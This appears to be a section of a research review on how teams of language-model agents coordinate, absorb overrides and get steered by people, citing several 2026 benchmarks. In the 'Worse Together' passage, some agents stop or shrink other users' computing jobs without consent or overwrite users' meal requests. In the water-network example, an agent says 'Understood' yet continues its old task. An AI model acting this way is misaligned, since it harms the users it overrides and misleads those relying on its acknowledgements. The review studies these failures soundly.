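A team can adapt to an override only if its members use what they learn about one another. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. In each, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change overlapping code. They work in separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. Software then merges the copies and tests both features. Nobody intervenes, so the benchmark measures conflict between agents.

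Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Letting agents exchange messages made no significant difference to their success, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps messaging. Messages did reduce clashes between edits to the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the clash rate was 29%, compared with 51% otherwise. But agreeing on who edits which lines is not enough, as in one case where two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use. The shop's agents had the same problem with dollars and cents.

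The researchers read through 50 failures and assigned each a cause:

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly explained what it was doing, but the other worked as if this were not happening |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised, or gave its partner no way to check |
| Communication | 26% | The agents did not exchange the necessary information, for example because a question went unanswered |

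Failures of expectation are especially relevant to overrides because they happened after the agents had received the information. If the user asks the back-end agent to announce the change to cents, the test agent may receive the message and still write its tests for dollars. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the failures did not come from weak programming skills, since the same models did much better when one agent had the whole job.

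An agent may also fail to react to a change it can observe directly. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents in simulated kitchens often continued with an outdated task after their partner had visibly switched to another. They propose software that estimates the partner's current task from its movements, then interrupts the agent and makes it plan again if the latest movements would be very unlikely for that task. The software interrupts only if the estimate was stable and confident beforehand, because a single odd movement may mean nothing.

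Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could achieve similar scores, but they replanned more than 100 times per game, far more than the selective method. The partners changed course on their own, so this study does not measure the effects of an override either. Its method would help a redirected robot's teammates if they can see it move, but not the shop's test agent, which cannot see the user's private instruction.

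### Agents that undo one another's work

When agents share a resource, one agent can cancel or overwrite another's work. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users an agent each, and all the users depended on the same limited resource. These groups are not strictly teams, because each agent serves a different person's goals. The study measures conflict between agents, and no operator intervenes.

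The researchers compared such groups with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request. They used 77 scenarios and up to five models. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with separate agents that could message one another:

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for overnight computing jobs | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with four or eight users, if a lead ranked jobs by value |
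| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% | 97%, if everyone had the order of priority and a lead dropped the last item |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3%, with stricter instructions for booking |

The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The third gives the share of urgent patients the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

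The repairs worked for different reasons. With the computing budget, no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most, so the lead did. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents that had the order of priority did about as well without a lead. In the clinic, agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. The new instructions prohibited this and required agents to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call.

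In the computing setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent can therefore improve the group's result at the expense of the user whose job it stops, and the total score alone would not show the harm to that user.

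The fourth setting involved group meals and trips. In each scenario, one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. At least one agent overwrote the request in 65% to 77% of the runs with separate agents, depending on the model, but the researchers did not establish that the overwriting caused the poorer results.

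Late reading is a likelier cause. The request had gone to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of runs, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The group honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs if it was in context, and in 19% to 36% if it was not. The researchers then repeated runs that had failed, with different repairs:

| Change before the repeat | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
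|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The ordering agent must first read all its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Appointing a lead made almost no difference here, because a lead with unread messages can make the same mistake. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped much more. In a separate test, written rules against overwriting other users' choices and against ordering too early helped somewhat, but agents still overwrote requests. Ma and colleagues' results also need a comparison with plain reruns, because nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs in the first row succeeded on a second attempt without any repair.

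### People steering a team

Few studies have measured human overrides of language-model teams. Epperson and colleagues tested their debugging tool with 14 people at Microsoft. Six looked for errors in failed runs, and the other eight then had 30 minutes to steer the agent team to the right answer. The researchers used only two tasks, which they chose because the agent team consistently failed them. One task was to find how many times a certain baseball player had batted in the 1977 season.

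Two of the eight participants got the team to the exact answer. Participants mostly gave more detailed instructions, simplified an agent's task or changed the plan. They spent much of their effort working out what had happened. The failed runs contained 71 and 90 messages, and people in the first group read for about ten of their 15 minutes before editing anything. Participants valued being able to go back and change a message, which the second group rated 4.9 out of 5.

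The study provides little evidence about losses among teammates. An edit resets the whole team, so no agent should continue with work based on the old version. The tool might therefore fix the problems caused by private overrides, but the reset also removes the harm that an experiment would have to measure.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people corrected faulty team plans, displayed as a diagram of steps and the data passing between them. They could edit steps by hand, ask a language model to rewrite the whole plan or, in one version of the tool, select a part for it to rewrite. They produced slightly better plans with the version that lacked this option. They checked results less carefully as they got tired, while their trust in the software grew. This part of the study measures human changes to a shared plan. Most participants corrected the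 plan before running it, so they rarely interrupted an agent at work.

The researchers then tested automated edits on 1,150 plans that they had deliberately broken. For the mathematics tasks, they ran the repaired plans to see whether the answers were correct:

| Repair needed | Model rewrites the whole plan | Model rewrites only the selected part |
|---|---|---|
| Change the description of a step | 86% | 90% |
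| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% |
| Average | 84% | 55% |

Rewriting only part of the plan left all the other steps unchanged, as intended. This worked when the repair was confined to that part, but adding a step or merging parallel steps usually changes how the rest of the plan fits together. The model had seen only the selected steps and their inputs and outputs. Letting it read the whole plan raised the average to 66%.

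The agents were not carrying out these plans, so they had no work to discard. The results still support using what a change affects to decide who should hear about it, as in the shop example.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have overridden one language-model agent in a working team and separately measured what its teammates lost. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It simulates a team whose objective changes during a run, while the agents keep their old assignments until they learn of the change and act on it. The software records which agents have received the notice, acknowledged it and adopted the new objective, so it can count work on the old objective separately for agents that had received the notice and agents that had not.

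The researchers illustrate the difference with two agents repairing a water network when the priority changes to delivering bottled water. Agent A receives the update and replies "Understood", but continues the repair and does not tell agent B, which is cut off from communication. Both agents waste effort on the repair, but only A has the information to stop.

One fix made an agent pass on any waiting notices before continuing its own work. The team completed its task in all four test settings with this rule, but in only one with a similar agent that lacked it. However, each run had only one language-model agent, and its two partners followed fixed programs. The new objective also applied to the whole team, whereas an override may change only one agent's task. The result therefore shows that passing on news promptly can determine whether a team finishes its task, but not how language-model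 teammates would respond to an override.

In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three language-model agents plan a trip, and the researchers put the wrong destination in the booking agent's private instructions. This automated edit resembles an override, although the wrong destination is there from the start. As the title indicates, an automated judge counted agents' reports of a teammate's mistake as errors. An experiment using such a judge would overstate the harm, because it would penalise the teammates that noticed the problem.

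The effect of an interruption on the interrupted agent is better measured. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, had a simulated user interrupt single web-browsing agents with new information. When the user added a requirement, the average number of actions changed by less than one for each of six models, although most of the models produced noticeably more text. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, met the updated request in about 55% of 165 tasks. These agents had no teammates, so the study covers only the direct effect of an interruption.

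The closest measure of the indirect loss is the increase from 9.2 to 24.1 turns per task under untrained steering. This increase includes work repeated by agents whose messages the steering agent rejected, so it does not measure the loss to their teammates alone. The existing evidence supports the claim that changing one agent's input can make a whole team do worse, but it does not show how much of that loss comes from teammates acting on outdated information.

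An experiment could measure the disruption from instructing only one agent by running the same job in three versions. In the shop example, the user would leave the first team alone, tell only the back-end agent in the second team to use cents, and tell every agent in the third team at once. The researchers would then count how much work the test and front-end agents had to discard or repeat. The difference between the first and third versions would show how much of that work came from the change itself, and the difference between the second and third would show how much came from those two agents not being told. Each version would need many runs because language-model teams can succeed or fail by chance.
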